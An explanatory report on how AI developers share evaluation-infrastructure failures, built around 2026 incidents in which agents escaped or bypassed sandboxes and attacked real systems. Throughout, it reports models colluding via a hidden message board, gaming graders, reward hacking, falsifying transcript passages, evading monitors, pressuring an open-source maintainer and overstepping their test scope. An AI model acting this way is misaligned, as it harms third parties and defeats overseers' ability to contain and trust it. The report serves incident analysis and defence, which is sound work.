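# Sharing evaluation-infrastructure failures among competing AI developers

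## What an evaluation-infrastructure failure is and why a competitor would want to know

AI developers test their models to learn what the models can do and how they behave, and they use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. A test of a chatbot can be a list of questions with an answer key. Current models also act as agents, which means that they run code, browse the web and operate other software over many steps. Testing an agent requires an evaluation environment, which consists of the computers, network, tools, tasks and scoring code used in the test. An evaluation-infrastructure failure is a fault in this environment or in how people run it, rather than in the model. Rival companies tend to have the same faults because they rely on the same public tests, software and working habits, so a fault that one company finds may be undetected at another.

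### How a test works

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the usual terms. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including the model's reasoning and tool calls. A grader, which can be a program or another model, gives the score. It often checks the final state of the environment and ignores the model's own account. For example, if an agent outputs a message that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation is in the database.

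*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs done at the command line. A benchmark is a published set of tasks that many groups use to compare models. The paper compares a task to a timed exam. Each task has a written instruction, a prepared computer with software and files, a known-correct solution, grading code that runs once the agent stops, and limits on time, memory and processing power.

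The agent usually works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching outside systems. The isolation is seldom total, because useful tools depend on outside resources. OpenAI's test environment, for example, gave agents a command line, the Python programming language, a browser and a way to install software packages, which had to come from outside the sandbox.

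Cybersecurity tests put the most strain on this arrangement. In the common "capture-the-flag" format, the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers often run these tests with the model's safeguards off. A released model comes with classifiers, which are filters that block requests for things like malware. These filters would obscure what the model itself can do, which developers want to know partly so they can design the filters. With the filters off, developers have to rely on containment to prevent harm that the filters would have blocked.

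Many of these tests also involve a third-party evaluator, an outside company or institute that builds or runs tests for a developer. Examples include Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity environments for Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers.

### Five kinds of failure

Broken isolation is the easiest failure to picture. OpenAI's agents got their software packages through Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted as a controlled source. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the public internet.

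Some tasks are impossible, or broken in a way that makes an honest solution fail. On May 8, 2026, during a training run, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, with no internet access to fetch them. The agent looked for a way around the block and tried unsuccessfully to get outside access through Artifactory. Most broken tasks are more mundane. One Terminal-Bench task told the agent to improve a database query, but the grader failed any solution that changed the database file at all, a rule that was not in the instructions. According to Anthropic, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

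Careful review does not remove all of these faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, model-assisted review and deliberate attempts to exploit it before release, and Buchanan and colleagues still found issues in 28 of its 89 tasks. In 43% of those tasks, something outside the task, such as a software version or a web page, had changed since release. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes a similar audit of ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks, and lists 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed, including specification errors that made tasks unsolvable.

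A gameable grader gives credit to a model that has not done the task. On some coding benchmarks, for instance, the scoring program accepts test results that the model can alter. For *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor that reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Graders are sometimes too strict as well, but *Veritas* (2026), an audit of the official graders of six benchmarks, found leniency much more common. In one set of 82 tasks, 27 had at least one defect that the auditors confirmed by running it.

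Whether the model "meant" to cheat does not affect whether a measurement is valid. NIST, the US standards institute, goes by the evaluator's intent, so if the model got its score in a way the evaluator did not intend, the test has measured something else. The problem is not limited to one company's models. When AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, every model it examined attempted it. The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

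When an evaluation fails because the developer and vendor misunderstood each other, there is no single broken part to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a failure. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have internet access. The prompt and the environment would each have suited some other test, but together they led Claude models to enter the real systems of outside organizations. Neither company knew of the mismatch until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

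Without monitoring, an evaluation's other faults can continue unnoticed. AISI did not monitor a July 2026 evaluation as it ran, and agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic through general monitoring three days after the behavior began. Faults can also continue when monitoring raises an alarm but nobody acts on it. On June 27, a security tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

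### When the environment and the model are both at fault

The distinction between a fault in the environment and a fault in the model is clear in theory but can be hard to apply, as one of the Anthropic cases shows. Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag task that had internet access by mistake. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, and fifteen real systems installed it.

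Anthropic's first account, on July 30, called this and two similar events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, as its prompt had told it. In a follow-up assessment in September, Anthropic withdrew that reading and described biased reasoning and recklessness instead. It said it had inferred too much about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

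The experiments behind the change are fairly persuasive. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of them real, while the model in the original run had clearly made that judgment in about 1% of its steps. Researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model noted that its target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route. Anthropic acknowledges that replays are an imperfect copy of the original situation, but a model that had merely trusted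 its prompt should have changed its behavior more.

The environment was also at fault. Anthropic still believes that none of these events would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* also indicates that the model and the setup both made a large difference. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with seven models and counted 19 out-of-scope actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35 runs, and the other five models took none. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to conclude that no in-scope solution existed, but agents also went out of scope in runs where they had what they needed.

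The label given to a failure affects who reads the report. Engineers who configure networks, at the company concerned and at any rival that receives the report, are likely to read about an "operational failure", while those who train models have little reason to. If the same incident is labeled "recklessness in Claude Mythos 5", it is more likely to reach the people who train models than the network engineers, and a competitor may reasonably decide that it doesn't concern them and never check its own vendor's network settings. The operational label also reflects better on the model's developer, which is a reason for some caution when the developer applies it in the first week.

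### Near misses, incidents and where each should go

An incident is a failure that caused harm or unauthorized effects outside the test. A near miss is a failure that could have caused an incident but did not, because of luck or a later safeguard. AISI's July test counts as an incident because agents acted against real people and organizations without permission, although AISI found no real-world harm. The blocked spreadsheet agent at OpenAI was a near miss. By May 26, less than three weeks later, other agents had reached the internet through a weakness of the same type in the same program, which illustrates why it is useful to hear about a near miss in time. Anthropic found more near misses when it scanned its recent internal tests. Models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these cases compromised outside systems.

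Companies and governments have several ways of passing such knowledge on, and people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, tried to separate them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). In that paper, information sharing means a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in all directions, does not wait for a triggering event, and depends on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs one way, is usually required by a law or order, and serves oversight. Incident response means containing an event and recovering from it under time pressure, and is mainly the job of the affected developer's own technical, legal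 and security teams.

The Forum thinks companies should share near misses mostly on a voluntary basis. It argues that many will never meet the threshold for a formal report, and that a legal threshold low enough to catch them would give companies a reason to stop volunteering early warnings. It adds that companies will hold back if taking part in a sharing group can itself trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that would have these duties, so one would expect it to prefer narrow ones. The argument is sound, but it doesn't address how much companies will volunteer when nothing obliges them to.

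### Why the same fault turns up at several companies

The most obvious reason a competitor would want to know is that every developer reporting a score on a public benchmark runs the same tasks and graders, faults included. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench and retested 19 agents from multiple providers, the overall ranking barely changed, but some individual results changed more. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, gained over seven percentage points more than the general trend predicted and climbed three places, while OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, gained less than predicted. A developer whose model loses points to a broken grader has an obvious interest in hearing about it, but a rival that benefits from the fault has less reason to report it.

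Shared software spreads faults in the same way. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory, a commercial product, to its maker, JFrog, because any other customer might have been exposed. Developers also share evaluators. All four incidents that Anthropic eventually found took place in environments built by the same partner, and AISI gave its misconfigured challenge to models from more than one developer.

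Testing habits are harder to trace than software, and probably matter as much. AISI describes testing with filters off and the internet on as "common practice" in the field, and says it failed to revisit the risk quickly enough as models improved. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. Loopholes also recur. NIST cites the nonprofit evaluator METR, which saw models modify scoring code, and the evaluator Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Users of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified found agents reading a project's future state from its version history.

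### What faulty environments do to a model

The failures so far have led to a wrong score or an escape. In August 2026, Anthropic published evidence that defective environments can also change the model, although that evidence came from training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. If cheating scores well, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking.

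By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the production set for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software and review process. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in production during the freeze. Some rewarded cheating, while others contained broken tasks or were set up incorrectly. None went back into use until its owners had repaired it. Some faulty environments were still missed, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

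To see what such defects could do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that in simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked third-party systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Before this training, the model never carried out an unauthorized attack. In a later simplified re-creation of the OpenAI events, a model trained this way attacked the simulated target in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

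The experiment does not show how much harm an ordinary share of defects does, because all 80 of its environments were hackable. The tenth that Anthropic flagged were mixed in with sound ones and included tasks that were merely broken. The experiment also took place entirely in simulation, and the model appeared well behaved where no grader was visible. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor in the real incidents, and when Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its biased reasoning, it found no definitive root cause.

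The finding applies only in part to tests. A test normally doesn't change the model, so a gameable grader makes the measurement unreliable but doesn't teach the model anything. But test and training environments are similar. OpenAI ran both on the same container service, which relied on the same Artifactory, and the research model that drove the July break-in had trained during the weeks when that route to the internet was open. A developer that hears of a hackable test from a rival therefore has good reason to check its own training environments for the same fault, which would do more harm there.

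## How one disclosure led to others in the summer of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that models under test had left their sandbox and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. By August 6, Anthropic, AISI and Meta had each disclosed a case of its own, and OpenAI had reported two more. Those weeks are the best evidence so far of what happens when one AI developer tells the others about a failed test, but the sample is small and messy. Some of the later discoveries followed from OpenAI's announcement, at least one did not, and three of the companies had run into the same fault at a shared vendor.

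### From Hugging Face to OpenAI

The first disclosure came from the victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's research network, which nobody yet connected with Hugging Face. Responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face about them on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside storage account. Once both companies had evidence to compare, they realized in less than a day that they were investigating the same event.

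The agents had escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software the sandbox depended on. OpenAI's first announcement left out much that other companies wanted to know. Three days later, OpenAI was promising a technical report but gave no date for it, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on August 26. A competitor needs to know the method of escape to fix the same flaws, but it can search its own logs without that information. Anthropic had already started searching its records on July 23, so the fact of the escape was evidently enough to act on.

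### What Anthropic found and what it missed

Anthropic said it began its review because of OpenAI's announcement. Within a day it had seen signs that Claude had reached the internet, and it halted all its cybersecurity tests. By Friday, July 24, it had found three incidents, across six runs, among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gotten online. The following Monday it notified the three organizations that Claude had attacked, along with Irregular, the vendor whose environments Claude had been using. It published its findings on July 30 and encouraged other labs to do similar reviews.

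Anthropic had searched for any internet access from environments that should have been sealed. A search only for OpenAI's exploit would have found nothing, because Claude had reached the internet through a network path left open by mistake.

In the case with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before it concluded that the company was real and stopped. The third was Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI. The earliest incident dated from April, and no one outside Anthropic had reported any of them. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. PyPI's automated systems had deleted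 the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own transcripts.

Anthropic's first search was quick and skipped a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. If a company searches for two days after a rival's warning and finds nothing, that is weak evidence that it had no incidents.

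### A test that was online on purpose

AISI's case came to light in the same week, but in a different way. On July 25 it started a routine evaluation in which agents had live internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. On July 28 its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. The 19 out-of-scope actions came from only 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI concedes that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

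The dates suggest that a public disclosure may not be enough. AISI started this evaluation four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic had halted its own cybersecurity tests, and it had almost certainly seen the news. But OpenAI had described a defeated sandbox, and AISI's sandbox held throughout, so a careful reader of OpenAI's announcement could have checked the sandbox, found it sound and carried on.

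AISI told OpenAI about the episode on August 3, and both published the next day. OpenAI (2026) added that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view. Two competitors' models were thus involved in the same failure, through an environment that neither company ran.

### One vendor behind three disclosures

Anthropic contacted Irregular on July 27. On July 29, the day before Anthropic published, Irregular privately told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI disclosed this on August 4, together with the AISI case.

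Meta disclosed an incident after Anthropic and OpenAI did, though sources differ on the date. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the news site The Information broke the story on August 6 and that Meta then confirmed it, while a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to August 5. Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, had used its unintended internet access to exploit a weakness at a company that Meta did not name. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective. The Information also reported that the model had changed things inside the other company's systems, but Meta had not confirmed this by August 10, according to *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps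 in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (Robinson, 2026).

Cyber Daily reported that Irregular told Reuters Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains the issue most fully, concentrating on a scenario in which the model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name, and their background check missed an obscure real domain that matched it. Most runs stayed inside the simulation. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations failed to do so, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring was little help because an agent following the instructions in such a test already looks like an attacker. Irregular says it fixed the problem before July 30.

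The explanation in Irregular's summary is too narrow. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in three different scenarios, and only one involved a clash of names. The clash explains where the models went in that scenario, but they could go there only because the network was open. Irregular says further down that most of the issues came from internet access controls, which is the better diagnosis, but a developer who read only the summary might check its fictional company names and leave the network alone.

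ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* wrongly reported that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's environment. OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, and AISI ran its own tests. ITPro also noted that Irregular lists Google as a customer.

Irregular was the only party that could see the fault across several companies, yet it was among the last to describe it publicly because it held its report until all the customers involved had commented. This was an understandable courtesy to clients, but it meant that other companies had to work out the common cause from separate announcements.

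### The dispute over Kimi K3

On August 6, Frontier Security, a US testing firm, announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. Kimi K3 is a freely downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. During a test of its defensive skills, the model found that it could reach the code-hosting site GitHub, then downloaded the benchmark's repository and read the answers.

Frontier had built the sandbox with Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Early coverage, such as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say*, described the environment as developed by the UK institute. AISI called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible". Ticong (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that AISI replied that users configure Inspect's controls themselves and that AISI publishes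 guidance on how to do so. According to Robinson, Frontier clarified on August 8 that the sandbox had blocked most of the web. GitHub had stayed reachable because of an allowlist, a list of permitted sites, meant for software maintenance.

AISI has the stronger argument, since the clarified facts show that Frontier's own settings were at fault. Frontier's other claim, that Kimi lacks the inner restraint of its American rivals, is not well supported either. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports Frontier's own warning that any capable model with command-line access will probe for such leaks. AISI had also already caught every OpenAI and Anthropic model it examined trying to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Frontier sells model evaluations, so it gains from attention to them. Moonshot neither ran the test nor made the disclosure, and Kimi attacked no outside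 system. The incident still offers a modest warning to anyone who runs a public benchmark that the site supplying software updates may also host the answers.

### Different faults, different checks

| Case | How the models got online | When it began | Who found it | How long it went unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face | Defeated sandbox | First internet access by May 26; Hugging Face breach on July 11 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on July 19 and 20 | A team saw signs within days; OpenAI grasped the whole after eight weeks |
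| Claude models in Irregular's environments | Path left open by mistake | January, for the earliest incident | Anthropic, on July 24 and in August | About seven months for the January incident, over three for the April one |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's environment | Path left open by mistake | Not stated | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | Not stated |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in Irregular's environment | Path left open by mistake | Not stated | Irregular, which told Meta | Not stated |
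| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Access granted on purpose | July 25 | AISI's security team, on July 28 | Three days |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Allowlist wider than intended | Not stated | Frontier Security | Not stated |

News reports tended to call all of these incidents escapes. Robinson objects, citing a client alert in which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned that a company that confuses the failures may fix the wrong thing. The objection is sound, because the failures needed different fixes. Trying every network path before the tests began would have caught Irregular's fault and Frontier's, but not OpenAI's, because that path opened only after agents had found previously unknown flaws. To guard against that kind of failure, a developer needs a second barrier that does not depend on the first, and someone watching. AISI's network worked as configured, but AISI had no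 limit on what agents could do once online and no monitoring during the run.

### The warning OpenAI already had

OpenAI had its own evidence that its agents were reaching the internet and did not need a rival to tell it. Agents in its training runs had been leaving one another notes in Artifactory since May 12, and by May 26 they had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team observed an agent doing both in late May. The responders who let a run continue after the June 27 alert had seen that its agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. Those agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws.

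On July 4 the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and crashed it. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The people leading the response didn't know about the message board or what the communication between agents implied, so they treated the event as a break-in. They took the server offline, revoked credentials, blocked the vulnerable paths and, on July 6, reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. This was a competent response by ordinary security standards. Testing resumed on July 7. On July 8 agents got online again through a different flaw and started a new message board, and on July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) list late May, June 27 and July 5 among the chances OpenAI missed.

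A report of the software flaw reached an outside company within about a day, but the knowledge that agents were cooperating and looking for ways out did not reach the right people inside OpenAI in five weeks. This is probably partly because reports of software flaws have a known recipient and a usual form. It is much less obvious who should get a report that agents are leaving each other notes, which concerns both security and the model's behavior. In line with this explanation, OpenAI is writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

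OpenAI also says that if its current system for monitoring models' reasoning had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, although OpenAI worked on these monitors with the benefit of hindsight. But an earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the people who received the June 27 alert let the run continue.

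### What outside investigators could and could not establish

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for their experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's report.

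About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the grader worked, more than to steal answers. Most could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check transcripts, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

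The most useful finding for a competitor is that many tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark appear to be impossible to solve as intended, since any developer that runs it gives its agents the same tasks. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had one of these tasks. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Before the incident, there were 198 tasks out of 898 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

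The investigators could say much less about OpenAI. The company limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The scope excluded the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned remedies. OpenAI is therefore the only source on why the late-May signs led to no action.

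The researchers' conclusions also depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it provided 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Jackson and Ford report that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said the researchers' understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" at that point. A company can influence outside researchers' conclusions even if it hides nothing, because the transcripts it considers relevant depend on its own theory of what happened.

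Three people could not read all the transcripts, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that these agents made errors and that it can't rule out deliberate deception. It estimates that the data covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and that about 7% of transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified.

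OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. METR states that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to the conclusions. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected their judgment calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Readers at other companies can rely on the report's findings about the agents, within the limits of the data, but its silence about OpenAI's management doesn't imply approval. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for its own four incidents: eight weeks with an option to extend, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff who may share confidential information.

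### What the first disclosure caused

The case that OpenAI's announcement caused Anthropic's review is strong. Anthropic says so, the dates fit, and a company has little to gain from crediting a rival for prompting its own discovery. By then, the first known incident in Irregular's environments had gone unnoticed for about six months. It might have come out soon even without the announcement, because AISI's discovery on July 28 mainly concerned an Anthropic model, and news of it could have prompted the same search in August. If so, OpenAI's disclosure brought Anthropic's discovery forward by perhaps a week or two.

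Anthropic then told the vendor, Irregular, which told OpenAI and Meta. As a result, eight days after OpenAI had admitted one failure, it received a private warning about another in its own testing that it had not known about. This is encouraging for a company wondering what it would get back from a disclosure.

Anthropic's public call for reviews had less visible effect, and none of these cases came to light because a lab had answered it. OpenAI heard from Irregular the day before the call went out, and Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. The call may have done more than the record shows, because labs that searched and found nothing had little reason to announce it.

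AISI found its case through its own monitoring, and nothing connects Frontier's test of Kimi K3 with OpenAI's announcement. The earlier disclosures may have made it easier for others to go public, since by August other organizations had already admitted to failures. This is a guess, and Meta's example is weak support for it, because according to Osmonbekov's account, Meta confirmed its case only after the press had reported it.

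It is harder to say what an earlier private warning would have prevented. A warning from OpenAI to its competitors in late May would have come too late for the January and April incidents at Anthropic. A warning from a competitor would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had the relevant knowledge and did not use it. Noticing the January incident when it happened would have helped most. Irregular could then have closed the network for all its customers, which would have prevented the April incident and probably most of the later ones. But someone would first have had to read the transcripts in January, because until then there was nothing to share.

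The clearest missed chance for one organization to warn another came in the last week of July. By July 24 Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems when it had an open internet connection. The next day AISI gave Mythos 5 an open internet connection, and over the following three days the model took nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's July 30 post lists Irregular, the affected organizations and PyPI as those it had notified, but not AISI. To prevent the episode entirely, Anthropic would have had to call AISI within a day of its own discovery and before it had told the victims, which is a lot to ask. But a call on Monday, July 27, could still have cut the episode short.

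OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog promptly and accurately on July 6, but two days later the agents were using a different one. By then, a call warning another developer about only the first flaw would have done little good. It would still have been useful to warn that agents stuck on impossible tasks will search for weaknesses in whatever their sandbox depends on.

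## Writing a report that another developer can act on

OpenAI's July 6 report to JFrog concerned one flaw in one product, and JFrog knew that product better than OpenAI did. A report to a competitor is harder to write because the reader runs different tests on machines the writer has never seen. It succeeds if an engineer at the other company can find out, preferably within a day, whether their own systems have the same fault. The writer has to decide whether the event is worth a competitor's time, record it, find the cause, remove anything dangerous or private, and describe a check the reader can run.

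### Which events are worth reporting

*Scoop*, an Axios story based on unnamed sources (Mills, 2026), reported that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The episodes included sandbox escapes, website hijackings and failed attempts to get around monitors. Some came from tests designed to provoke misbehavior, and most had caused no known real-world harm. The total is less startling given that a large developer carries out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in tests where the task had no other solution. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

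It makes more sense to write one report per cause than one per episode. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each of 30,000 episode reports would need about two and a half years to read them. Anthropic's six affected runs in July made up three incidents, but all depended on internet access that should have been closed, so a rival needed only one report.

The companies have started to group their cases, though mostly by what the model did. In September, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment and published six cases with it (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). It plans to publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts a set of minor cases into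 four kinds of behavior. In one, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages, which is specific enough for a rival to test its own tool right away. Another category, Claude's use of a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, describes what the model did but not which defense was missing.

Legal thresholds are a poor guide to what competitors need. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI. A voluntary US standard from October 2026 has a lower threshold. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published it as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, using the administration's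 term for the most advanced AI. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected. It also covers near misses. The agencies ask companies to score severity, but they list severity scores among the topics for future work.

Even this definition depends on what an agent did. A grader that passes unfinished work may never cause an agent to exceed its limits, yet every company that runs the same benchmark would want to know about it. For competitors, a better test is whether another developer could have the same fault and could check for it. Severity would then determine how quickly the report goes out. The May 8 incident at OpenAI, in which a spreadsheet agent tried and failed to get online, harmed nobody but would meet this test. A threshold this low will produce some false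 alarms, which is tolerable if each report includes a quick check for the fault.

### Recording the event and finding the cause

The natural response to a faulty environment is to shut it down and rebuild it, which can quickly destroy evidence. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a reporting scheme that a coalition including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike proposed in August 2026, has a useful list of what to save first. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would keep the prompts, the trace of the agent's actions, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. The federal practices also call for tamper-resistant logs, as Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, which is sensible because agents had falsified passages in some of the OpenAI transcripts that METR studied.

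The writer should trace the cause further back than the model's last action. In May and August 2026, a Claude model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. A report that said only that a model had submitted government forms would give a competitor little to act on. A competitor that also knows the practice page failed while the live site was reachable can make sure its own practice pages load before each run and test whether its agents can reach the real versions of whatever they are practicing on.

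A report should also separate observations from interpretation, because the interpretation may change. Anthropic revised its explanation of its models' behavior in September, but the observation that the network had been open still held, so any rival that had tested its own network in August had done so for a good reason.

Anthropic wrote the July account in the spirit of a "blameless postmortem", in which investigators look for missing safeguards rather than assign fault. It approached the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This is good practice when two companies share a failure, since each could otherwise stop investigating once it found the other's mistake. This approach also produced a list of missing checks that other companies can use: nobody had carefully tested every path to the internet beforehand, watched the logs live, or reviewed the transcripts and network logs thoroughly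 enough.

### What to leave out

A report should leave out working credentials, the names of victims, and instructions for exploiting an unfixed flaw. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It acknowledged that this meant giving less detail about each case.

The writer should still keep whatever identifies the fault, usually including the name of the vendor or product. Readers can hardly look for a vendor's fault without knowing the vendor, though they can test a network without knowing whom a model attacked. If the flaw is still unfixed, the report can describe a precaution and leave out how to exploit the flaw. For example, after the first Artifactory flaw, OpenAI could have advised others to put a second barrier around their package servers and monitor outgoing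 traffic.

### A template and a filled-in example

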